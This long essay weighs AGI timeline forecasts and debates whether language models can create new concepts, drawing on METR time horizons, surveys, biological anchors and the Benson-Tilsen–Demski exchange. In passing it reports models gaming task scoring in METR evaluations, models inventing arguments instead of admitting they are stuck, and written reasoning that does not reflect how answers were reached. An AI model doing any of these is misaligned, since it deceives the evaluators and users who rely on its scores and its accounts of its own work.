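In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey, the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked them to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) combined the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and estimated a 10 percent chance of reaching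 that point by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. The 2022 survey had put the 50 percent date 13 years later.

The survey also asked about "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2116, down from 2164 in the previous survey. That is still 69 years after the answer for the other milestone, though it should be no later, because a machine that can do every task can do every job made up of those tasks. The respondents can't have had a settled view of the date if asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" changed their answer this much.

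The date 2047 also depends partly on how the answers were combined. Each respondent gave only three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must fit a full curve to each set of three points and then merge thousands of curves into one, and that both steps involve judgement calls.

Another survey covered methods instead of dates. Of its 475 respondents, all members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is the closest measure of expert opinion on the dispute between Benson-Tilsen and Demski, but the question is imprecise. Someone could doubt that making models larger is enough and still expect companies to find the right changes in training within a few years, as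 Demski does.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy each month. Its report *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) includes few forecasts of AGI itself and focuses on outcomes that outsiders can check. For example, the median expert expected AI to assist in 18 percent of American work hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. According to the announcement *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and independently develops new cures for cancer, and a 28 percent chance to a slow one. One reader objected that the announcement had misreported the answers to this question, so the 23 percent may not be a straightforward probability.

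The exact terms of a forecasting question can matter a lot. On Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from volunteers, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) concerns a set of famous open problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. In mid-2026 its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035, with a 25% probability of a solution before 2030. An AI system seems to have solved one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. The question also requires that the AI worked independently and that a peer-reviewed journal published the result, so the forecasters could still be right about when all the terms will be met.

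The main figures look like this when placed beside their definitions:

| Forecaster | When | What arrives | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Trends and simulation |
| AI Futures Project | Nov 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Trends and simulation |
| Legg | Nov 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | Judgement |
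| OpenAI | Sept 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company goal |
| Hassabis | Oct 2026 | Full range of human cognition | Late 2028 or 2029 | Judgement |
| Demski | 2025 | Self-improving general intelligence | About 50% by 2029, 60% by 2030 | Judgement |
| Patel | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Judgement |
| Karpathy | Oct 2025 | AGI | About 2035 | Judgement |
| 2,778 AI researchers | Oct 2023 | Machines better at every task | 50% by 2047 | Survey |
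| 2,778 AI researchers | Oct 2023 | Machines better at every occupation | 50% by 2116 | Survey |
| Benson-Tilsen | 2023 | AGI that reshapes the world as humanity did | Median about 2075 | Judgement about missing ideas |

### Extending a trend

The best-known trend in AI forecasting comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR collects tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and records how long skilled people take to finish each one. It then runs a model on the same tasks many times. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve of this form:

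chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, not that the model works for two hours. METR then plots each leading model's horizon against its release date.

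*METR Time Horizons* notes that METR originally estimated that time horizons were doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR has since corrected its figure for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, to about 12 hours, and its current fit gives a doubling time of 129 days.

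A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from a horizon of 12 hours. If doublings continue to take 129 days each, that takes 490 days, so a model released in the middle of 2027 should reach it. At the slower rate METR found for the whole period since 2019, one doubling every 197 days, models would reach it early in 2028. A work year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away, so models would reach it in late 2028 at the faster rate and early 2030 at the slower one.

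These dates are less reliable than they appear. METR reported in January that the best models could already do nearly all the tasks in the set, leaving few that were hard enough to measure them. Metavert adds that METR has no time horizon estimate for several newer models. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes illegitimate because the model had gamed the scoring.

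Even a perfect measurement would not settle what horizon counts as powerful AI. The AI Futures Project says it is unclear which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would. The method also assumes that a long task needs more of the abilities that short tasks need. This is plausible for building a large program. The method is harder to apply to concept creation, because METR needs to know how long a task takes a person, and nobody can say how many hours it takes to invent the concept of curvature.

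In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to grade AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations. In mid-2024, models succeeded on roughly 60 percent of tasks that take people about an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded on more than 70 percent. If the trend continues, models will succeed on most text-based tasks 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030. These rates measure success at "minimally sufficient quality" on work that people already know how to do, so a company could automate a great deal with such a model even if the model never produced an original idea.

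#### From coding speed to automated research

The AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the group assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

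The forecast depends heavily on its inputs. An earlier METR study found speedups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought these were too low because enthusiastic users of AI were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated their own speedup at 4 times, but people may well exaggerate when rating themselves. The group also ran the forecast from time horizons and from company revenue, and got similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the parameters for all three forecasts.

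The full model makes an explicit assumption about abilities AI has not yet shown. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, and the group set the top of the curve above 100 percent so that AI eventually does everything. If the curve levelled off at exactly 100 percent, people would always do some important coding tasks better, which the group considers unrealistic. The choice matters because if 5 percent of the work by hours stayed permanently out of AI's reach, engineers could never work more than 20 times faster, even if AI did the rest instantly. Someone who thinks the remaining work will require new concepts would want to dispute this curve before the doubling times.

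METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecast in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even under the group's most aggressive model, the probability of a speedup that large by November was less than 4 percent.

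They used this result in two ways. The simpler method extends the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, in a straight line, and predicts a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. The other method keeps only the old model's simulated futures that match the new estimate of acceleration. Their median is February 2027, but it moves later when the group also requires a slower pace in May 2026 to match what it believes happened then. This filtered forecast relies on the few simulations that ran fast, from a model whose developers are still working out why it was wrong. It also depends heavily on METR's estimate. At the bottom of METR's range, the same 80 percent share would imply a speedup from AI of only about 1.2 times.

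Others can check the group's record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to 75 percent. By that measure, the scenario was too fast, but not by much. Its later stages depend on AI speeding up AI research. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his own view in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. He thinks self-improvement could fizzle out for lack of computing power or could go "vertical".

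### Estimating the computing power needed

In a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much computation it would take to train such a system and when someone would be able to afford it.

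Cotra started from the human brain, which by one estimate does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ simple calculations per second. A person reaches the age of 32 after about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up takes about 10²⁴ calculations, which is the lifetime anchor. The evolution anchor is the computation done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors and all the other animals alive at the same time, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹ calculations. She gave most of her probability to anchors in between. For these, she assumed a network roughly the size of the brain and used the behaviour of existing neural networks to estimate how much training it would need. She left about 10 percent for the possibility that none of the anchors was enough.

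She then projected three trends: cheaper computing, better algorithms and larger budgets. These gave a date when the supply of computation would reach each anchor, and she averaged the results, weighting each anchor by how likely she thought it was. The median was around 2050. In 2022 she moved her personal median to 2040.

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, which proved much too cautious. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that for language models it had halved about every eight months. A thousandfold saving takes ten halvings, or about 25 years at Cotra's rate and less than seven at Epoch's. The anchors have been harder to test. GPT-4's training probably used around 20 times the raw lifetime figure, and GPT-4 did not transform the world. This counts against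 the most optimistic anchor, but Cotra had given it a weight of only about 5 percent.

Forecasts based on biological anchors assume that enough computation will produce abilities not yet seen. Benson-Tilsen replied in 2023 that growth in one input brings AGI closer only if all the necessary inputs are growing, and he thinks that deep new ideas about intelligence are one of those inputs. He argues that this objection also applies to the evolution anchor because, although evolution had no ideas, somebody would still have to work out how to build an artificial evolution that makes progress. He expects the first attempts to produce nothing interesting.

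### Expert judgement

Legg, Hassabis and the survey respondents did not have to show a calculation. An expert who estimates a date by judgement can consider any evidence, including evidence that doesn't appear in any chart, but other people can't see which assumption the date depends on. If two experts both say 2035, one may expect current methods to improve slowly while the other expects new methods to replace them.

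Experts' views also differ by where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Most expected AI agents to grow from assistants into autonomous developers of AI. They disagreed about what would happen next, and those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. This difference could reflect knowledge, bias or both, because people at the companies see new models before release but also have money and reputations invested in rapid progress.

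Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that the general public and superforecasters (people with strong records in predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September. Most forecasters, however, correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now.

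The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Todd reports that over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were closer, giving a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to do so by 2040. Todd had given a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. He says this was partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having "genuinely novel insights".

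That is close to Benson-Tilsen's reason for expecting a long wait, and in this case it led to a badly wrong forecast. The gap may still be large elsewhere, since a hard new proof need not contain a new concept. But anyone who cites the gap as a reason to expect a late date now has to say which abilities AI still lacks.

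## The argument that training text does not teach discovery

Benson-Tilsen's answer is that AI still lacks the ability to discover things, and he blames this partly on what language models learn from. They learn mostly from text, and people usually write down what they found rather than how they found it. His remarks in the debate with Demski and in his 2023 post add up to an argument with four premises:

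1. A language model's concepts come mostly from its training data.
2. That data contains finished ideas, but not the false starts and discarded attempts that led to them.
3. Training on it therefore gives a model "fixed, partial concepts", which the model can combine but does not reshape to fit new contexts.
4. Further training adds more concepts of this kind without adding the ability to make them.

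The argument concerns training, not the transformer network. If all four premises are true, larger models trained on more text would know more without getting better at discovery. If one premise is false, a change in training may be enough, which would favour earlier dates.

### Concepts in the data

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen admits that premise 1 is "pretty vague", but he thinks even his opponents accept some version of it. When he describes something language models can't do, people who think the models are basically AGI tell him it wasn't in the data. That excuse only makes sense if a model's abilities come from its data.

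Demski agrees that language models mostly learn about chairs by copying from people. He thinks they can also pick up some concepts for themselves, and cites an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained a model on the inputs and outputs of a hidden function without giving it the rule. For example, the training data might include f(2) = 7, f(5) = 16 and f(10) = 31. When the researchers asked what f was, the model could sometimes write code for it, in this case code that computes 3x + 1. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model had only attached a name to ideas it already had. He seems right about this experiment. The model worked out a rule it hadn't been given, but it could already multiply and add, just as Fodor's learner could already think "small or red".

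Some commenters deny that "concepts" are a useful unit. They would rather look at which tasks a model can do, and they point out that benchmark scores keep rising. It is hard to say where one concept ends and another begins. Benson-Tilsen conceded this when a reader pressed him about angular momentum, and said that the history of most concepts is "smeared out". But we can restate premise 1 without the word, as the claim that models do best on tasks that resemble their training data. Rising scores are weak evidence against that claim, because benchmark designers need tasks that are short and easy to score, and developers can easily produce training data for such tasks.

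Premise 1 is therefore a fair description of pre-training. Reinforcement learning complicates it, because there a model also learns from its own attempts.

### The search that nobody writes down

A published proof usually gives the steps that worked, in an order that makes them easy to check. Suppose a proof has five steps, and the mathematician considered four options at each one. The paper contains five of those 20 options and leaves out the reasons for rejecting the other 15, so a student who only reads the paper gets little practice in choosing steps.

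Benson-Tilsen thinks nearly all mathematical writing leaves out the story of how a result was found, or tidies it up. George Pólya, Jacques Hadamard and Mikhail Gromov wrote about how mathematicians think, but he calls them exceptions. He doubts that most mathematicians could tell the full story even if they tried, because many ideas come and go in a moment and people can't observe most of what their minds do. For example, nobody has discovered by introspection how long a brain cell takes to grow new branches after a person learns something. He concludes, "The discovery process isn't trained."

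In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) asked 6,749 scientists to rate research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, a prediction that some expected effect does not exist, although human scientists do so more freely. The argument would predict a gap of this kind, since scientific journals publish relatively few null results and models may be copying the literature. The gap could also have other causes, such as training that rewards models for giving people something exciting to work on.

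But a model can sometimes learn a skill that people can't describe. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) used 700 real conversations between maths tutors and young children. Each one ended with a child's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. The researchers showed GPT-4o examples of these conversations and asked it to list the steps the experts seemed to follow. They then compared its list with one based on interviews in which experts explained their own decisions.

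GPT-4o gave better replies when it followed its own list than when it followed the experts' account. The same was true of human novices, with roughly 90 people in each group. The model had found a skill in the experts' behaviour that the experts could not fully put into words. But the improvement came mainly from how the experts talked to children, which was easy to see in their replies. An idea that a mathematician considers for two seconds and drops does not appear in what they write.

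#### Filling in the missing thoughts

Some developers have tried to reconstruct what writers leave out. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) treats web text as a compressed version of the thinking behind it. A model reads a passage, writes out the thoughts that might have produced it, and then trains on the thoughts and the passage together. The method is based on this equation:

p(Z, X) = p(Z) × p(X | Z)

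Here X is the text and Z is the hidden thinking. The term p(Z) is the probability of that thinking before anyone has seen the text, and p(X | Z) is the probability that the thinking would lead someone to write this text.

The equation also shows a limit of the method. Suppose a mathematician could have found a result either by drawing pictures or by working through small cases, and would have published the same proof either way. Then p(X | Z) is the same for both, so the proof is no evidence for one over the other. The model can only distinguish them using p(Z), its prior over how mathematicians work. It can learn to make unstated steps explicit, but it can't recover a way of searching that didn't affect the published text.

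Developers' instructions can narrow the result further. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to write the reasoning that connects two consecutive parts of a web page. The prompt specifies step-by-step derivations in simple, declarative language, with every word informative. A model that follows these instructions will produce a tidier argument than a real person's notes, with no false starts.

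#### Predicting inventive people

The machine-learning researcher François Fleuret argues more generally that a model that predicts what inventive people write must model how they invent. On this view, the search caused the text, so a good enough predictor will learn about the search even if the text leaves it out. The tutoring study shows that models do learn some unstated causes in this way.

The reply gives a reason to expect some learning about invention, but the pressure to learn it may be weak. Suppose that one token in 100,000 can be predicted well only by modeling the author's inventiveness. If a model learned to give such tokens a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.01, its penalty on each would fall by about 3.9, but its average penalty over all the text would fall by only 0.00004 per token. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model could become an excellent predictor while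 learning very little about invention.

The model also has an easier way to predict those tokens. Its training data includes the textbooks, lectures and encyclopedia articles that came after the discovery, so it can often reproduce the memorized idea without working out how someone reached it. Despite his optimism, Demski doesn't expect pre-training to make language models predict authors by simulating their brains, even if the models were a few orders of magnitude larger.

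Learning to predict the physical world instead of people's writing might not be enough either. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models lack a mechanism for abduction, or coming up with new hypotheses to explain something, and uses general relativity as his example. A Chinese commentary on his paper by 冷眸 (2026), *把爱因斯坦的知识喂给大模型，它能发明相对论吗？*, explains that the known errors in Newton's theory of gravity were tiny and people blamed them on an unseen planet. A system that learned only by reducing its errors would have had almost nothing to correct. Einstein instead imagined what a person inside a lift would feel. Zahavy thinks a model trained only on text has no physical experience to support such a thought experiment.

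This is a good objection to the idea that prediction alone leads to discovery. But physicists already knew that Newton's theory of gravity conflicted with special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905. A system that looked for contradictions between theories could have worked on this one without new observations.

Premise 2 therefore still holds for most text that people write. Fleuret's reply weakens the step from premise 2 to premise 3, because a model can sometimes learn about a process from its results.

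### Knowledge that stays in conversation

The sociologist of science Harry Collins made a related argument about communities in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (September 2026). He thinks human intelligence is found in groups rather than in individual brains, just as English exists only because a society speaks it. Scientists at the frontier keep meeting things they have no words for, and develop new language together as they work. A model trained on published text can imitate a member of such a community very well without being one, so Collins concludes that it can't make a genuine scientific discovery.

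Collins does accept that machines can discover a great deal. In what he calls "hypernormal" science, researchers already agree on the objects and the rules and only lack the time to work through all the possibilities. He puts molecular biology in this group, and he accepts that computers can also solve mathematical problems. He contrasts this kind of work with Kepler's work on the planets. In the 1980s, people claimed that an AI program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws, but Collins points out that BACON's users had given it data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler first had to separate the data from the noise.

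Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe a case in which the written record left out something essential. When the TEA laser was new, many scientists tried to build one from circuit diagrams. They put a heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the laser's top electrode. This kept the connecting wire short. A long wire has too much inductance, meaning it resists sudden changes in current. Scientists could succeed by copying the habit without knowing the reason, which appeared in the written literature only later.

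Collins and Thorne also give an example about judgement. Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that criticized the standard way of detecting the waves. One reader called it professionally done, but the physicists decided not to pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the style seemed wrong to them. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking to one another. They doubt that statistics from published papers could replace this, because a filter based on what is already common would also reject every radical new idea.

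Collins and Thorne explain the improvement of language models in a similar way. In 2023, ChatGPT failed a deliberately easy variant of the Monty Hall problem, a famous probability puzzle, but about a year later, models could solve it. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had written more about the variant or corrected the models by hand, not because the models reasoned better. That could be true of one well-known puzzle, but it can't explain how models proved theorems in 2026 that nobody had proved before.

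The laser case is strong evidence that published text leaves out things scientists need. But it shows that models lack access to this knowledge, which is easier to fix than a lack of ability. Collins and Thorne can imagine placing a model in a community of physicists to learn from their conversations. They think it would need a structured education first, as a physicist does, and they warn that letting models learn from uncontrolled speech would be dangerous. Even so, a laboratory that let a model read its messages and listen to its meetings would remove part of the barrier.

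Collins also gives too little weight to the difference between forming a new idea and getting a community to adopt it. Other chemists decided whether Kekulé's ring would enter the language of chemistry, but Kekulé could think of it before any of them accepted it. Collins could answer that Kekulé had learned chemistry from other chemists. Language models have also learned a lot from chemists, though only through their writing.

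### Partial concepts and fluent talk

A child who thinks of multiplication as repeated addition can work out 4 × 3 as 3 + 3 + 3 + 3, but not ½ × ⅓, because nobody can add something half a time. The child has to reshape the concept, perhaps by thinking of multiplication as the area of a rectangle. A ½ by ⅓ rectangle has an area of ⅙, and a 4 by 3 rectangle still has an area of 12. Benson-Tilsen thinks language models can combine concepts and draw new conclusions from them, but don't reshape them like this. He expects that any trained model will be unable to use some new analogies that people can use easily.

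Premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 2. The child may have learned multiplication from a textbook that contained nothing about how people discovered it, and still be able to reshape the idea. A learner who already knows how to rework ideas needs only the finished ones, so supporting premise 3 requires evidence about the models themselves.

In the 2025 debate, Demski described using language models as a kind of interactive textbook on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. He found no flaws in their explanations. But when he asked a model to apply the theory in a slightly new way, it made basic mistakes, like a student who has memorized the textbook without doing the exercises.

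This would surprise us in a person. Someone who talks fluently about category theory can almost always recognize its structures in unfamiliar places and say what would happen if one of their properties changed. Benson-Tilsen says we can't infer understanding from fluent talk in language models, because developers train them so heavily on the kinds of performance that normally reveal understanding.

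Fluent talk is much weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a model trained on textbooks than when it comes from a person. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose we start out 50 percent confident that a speaker understands category theory. If 90 percent of people who understand it can talk fluently about it, and only 1 percent of people who don't understand it can, then hearing a person talk fluently should raise our confidence to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.01), or about 99 percent. But suppose a model would talk fluently 95 percent of the time if it understood and 70 percent of the time if it didn't. Its fluent talk should raise our confidence only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70), or about 58 percent.

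*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a direct test of seven models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time but often failed to use the ones they had defined correctly, so their definitions were poor evidence of understanding. The paper calls the share of wrong answers on questions that require using a correctly defined concept the "potemkin rate", after the fake villages in the Russian legend.

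These results are better evidence of a partial limit than of a fixed one. They come from models of 2025 or earlier, and Demski had not tried his category theory questions on reasoning models. He also suspected that some failures came from training models to satisfy every request, which led them to invent an argument rather than admit they were stuck. Better training could correct that. A model's weights stay the same while it works, so its ability to reshape a concept during that time depends largely on in-context learning.

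#### The missing update

According to Benson-Tilsen, when a language model does something impressive, people conclude that it is more generally intelligent than they expected. He thinks they should also conclude that the task required less general intelligence than they had thought, and he calls this second conclusion the "missing update".

Playing chess well takes a person a great deal of thought, but programs that could do nothing else beat the best players by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Benson-Tilsen's own example is a search engine. Someone who didn't know that people had written all the web pages might type a few words, get back an excellent poem, and conclude that computers had learned to write poetry.

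Demski accepts something like the missing update. He expected a machine that could converse this well to have much more "actual understanding", and was surprised that language models didn't. This is one reason he keeps two scenarios in mind. In the one with longer timelines, Benson-Tilsen is right and fluent conversation needs less understanding than people thought. In the one with shorter timelines, today's models are like the first airplanes, and they will gain the missing abilities as developers improve them.

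He also worries about what he calls a "god of the gaps" argument. If we decide after every success that the task didn't need creativity, no success can count as evidence of creativity. The best protection is to say in advance what would count. Benson-Tilsen has partly done this by predicting that in the next few years language models probably won't come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians. It is fair for people to apply the missing update to a task a model has done, such as passing an exam, but not to use it as an excuse to throw out a test they had agreed on.

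The argument could also favour shorter timelines. If many tasks need less general intelligence than people thought, those tasks may include some of the work of building better AI.

### What further training adds

Premise 4 is plausible if further training means more pre-training on human-written text. It is less plausible for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because the model learns from reasoning it wrote itself, including false starts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting reasoning behaviours as arising spontaneously.

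A behaviour can appear during training without being new to the model, though. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. Pre-trained models already sometimes backtrack and check their work, and one group found that reinforcement learning mainly teaches them when to do so. Another group recovered much of the benefit of reinforcement learning in Alibaba's Qwen3 by starting its answers with a short cue such as "Alright". If a one-word cue can bring out the better reasoning, most of the ability must already have been in the model.

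Researchers try to separate new abilities from old ones with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a pre-trained model solves a certain problem 2 percent of the time. Its pass@1 is 0.02, but its pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, is 0.87. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 60 percent, the model becomes far more useful, although it could usually have found a solution in 100 tries before that training. If the success rate is zero, pass@k is also zero for any k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning then has no success to reward, so the model learns least from the problems that most require a new way of thinking.

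As a remedy, the paper proposes a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems. A model that has learned to solve an easier, related problem may occasionally solve the original, and training can then reinforce those successes. The paper argues that this can take a model beyond what its pre-trained version could do. If so, premise 4 is false as a general rule about reasoning, though a new way of solving problems need not involve a new concept.

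For concept creation, it may not matter much whether reinforcement learning adds an ability or only strengthens a rare one. Suppose a pre-trained model hits on a useful new concept once in 10,000 attempts. Training that raised this to once in 100 would make the model useful for research. But if the initial rate is zero, there is no ability to strengthen. Demski thinks current models are slightly creative, so he can expect a lot from this kind of training, whereas Benson-Tilsen sees little to strengthen. Evans found that reasoning models explored a wider range of hypotheses than other models, which tended to produce the same few ideas. This suggests that the newer training at least doesn't narrow the models' search.

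Demski expects the pressure to invent new abstractions to grow as problems get harder. A model can improve at proving theorems for a while by learning more standard tactics, but he thinks it will eventually have to invent new abstractions in its written reasoning to understand the problem.

#### Agents' records of failure

Agents also weaken premise 2. An agent that spends hours on a problem leaves a record of the commands that failed, the approaches it gave up and often its reasons for giving them up. Mathematicians rarely publish such records, but developers can collect them from agents in bulk and train new models on them.

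These records may not be accurate accounts of how the agent found its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding only the final answer does not ensure that the written reasoning leads to it. The model that did the work can still improve, because training adjusts the weights that produced a correct result even if the written reasoning did not lead to that result. The problem is greater for a second model trained on the records, since it may learn to imitate an explanation that had little to do with the discovery.

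Benson-Tilsen's other objection applies even if the records are perfect. Evolution selected brains for how well they worked over a whole lifetime, so a genetic change that improved thinking after 20 years could spread just as well as one that helped within half a second. AI developers mostly train models on single tasks, which are short in comparison. He therefore expects AI to be unusually good at skills that produce benefits quickly and weak at those that produce them slowly. Demski agrees with this description but not with the long timelines that Benson-Tilsen draws from it.

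Many concepts take time to prove useful. If a model came up with curvature while working on one problem, and the idea led to the correct answer, training would strengthen the reasoning that produced it. But if curvature did not help with that problem and would have made the next 50 easier, training that scored each problem separately would not reward the model for inventing it.

Premise 4 is therefore too strong as a claim about all current methods. Reinforcement learning gives models practice at searching, which human text mostly doesn't provide, but much less practice at forming ideas whose value appears only later. Developers can change this by giving agents longer projects and rewarding them for ideas they reuse. However, each trial then takes longer and costs more, and it becomes harder to tell which ideas helped.

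## Whether fixed weights, network depth and slow learning rule out new concepts

Even ideal training data would not help if language models lacked a mechanism that concept creation requires. Critics say the models lack weights that keep changing after training, enough successive steps of computation, a way to go beyond the patterns they learned in training, or the ability to learn from a few examples. Only the limit on computation has been proven for the transformer itself, and letting the model write out its reasoning removes most of that limit. The other complaints are mainly about how developers train and run transformers, though these problems may still be hard to fix.

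### Fixed weights

A deployed language model may work something out in one conversation and have no trace of it in the next, because its weights stay the same. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that longer inputs and better notes cannot make up for fixed weights.

Byrnes's examples of "real" continual learning are the human brain and AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In both, learning permanently changes the connections that produce the next action, and later learning builds on earlier learning. He thinks people often confuse this with keeping track of information, as when a model saves a user's favourite colour in a file. By contrast, someone who spends 20 years in a field acquires new ways of thinking, and no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip those years.

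Byrnes illustrates the point with linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, which are grids of numbers that can describe how to stretch or rotate space. He predicts that if developers removed every trace of the subject from the training data, trained a new model, and then put several linear algebra textbooks in its input, the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. Almost every sentence in the textbooks connects one unfamiliar concept to another. A student can make sense of this over several weeks because her brain changes as she reads. The model has to make sense of it within one pass through its layers, and its weights are the same for the thousandth token it writes as for the first.

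Nobody has run this experiment, as Byrnes acknowledges. His indirect evidence is that companies spend billions of dollars on pre-training data, and that models fail more often in unusual private codebases whose complications appear nowhere online. Both facts fit his view, but they would also fit a model that could learn new concepts from its input, only slowly or unreliably.

#### Can written notes replace changing weights?

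One reader replied that the model can write down what it understands. After working through a passage, it might write that a matrix is a rule for moving every point in space. Its early layers could then use that sentence directly, and the stored keys and values for those tokens would do much of what changed weights do. The reader conceded that current models are bad at this but thought reinforcement learning could teach them to write explanations suited to their own layers. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain such sentences, so the model's notes would only add more of them.

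The answer depends partly on how much the model has to unpack at once. Suppose understanding a problem requires a chain of 10 new definitions, each built on the one before, and unpacking each definition takes five layers. That would use 50 of GPT-3's 96 layers, and a chain of 20 would need 100, which is more than the model has. But the model can shorten the chain by writing a note, such as "this matrix doubles widths and triples heights", and continuing from there without unpacking the general definition of a matrix. No textbook contains that note, because it is specific to the problem. Byrnes's answer therefore seems too strong, though it may hold for concepts that nobody can restate in terms the model already knows.

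In 2024, Google ran a test somewhat like the one Byrnes describes, using a language instead of a branch of mathematics. It gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and example sentences for Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned to translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. But *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) later found that nearly all the benefit came from the example sentences rather than the grammatical explanations. This supports Byrnes, at least for the models of that time.

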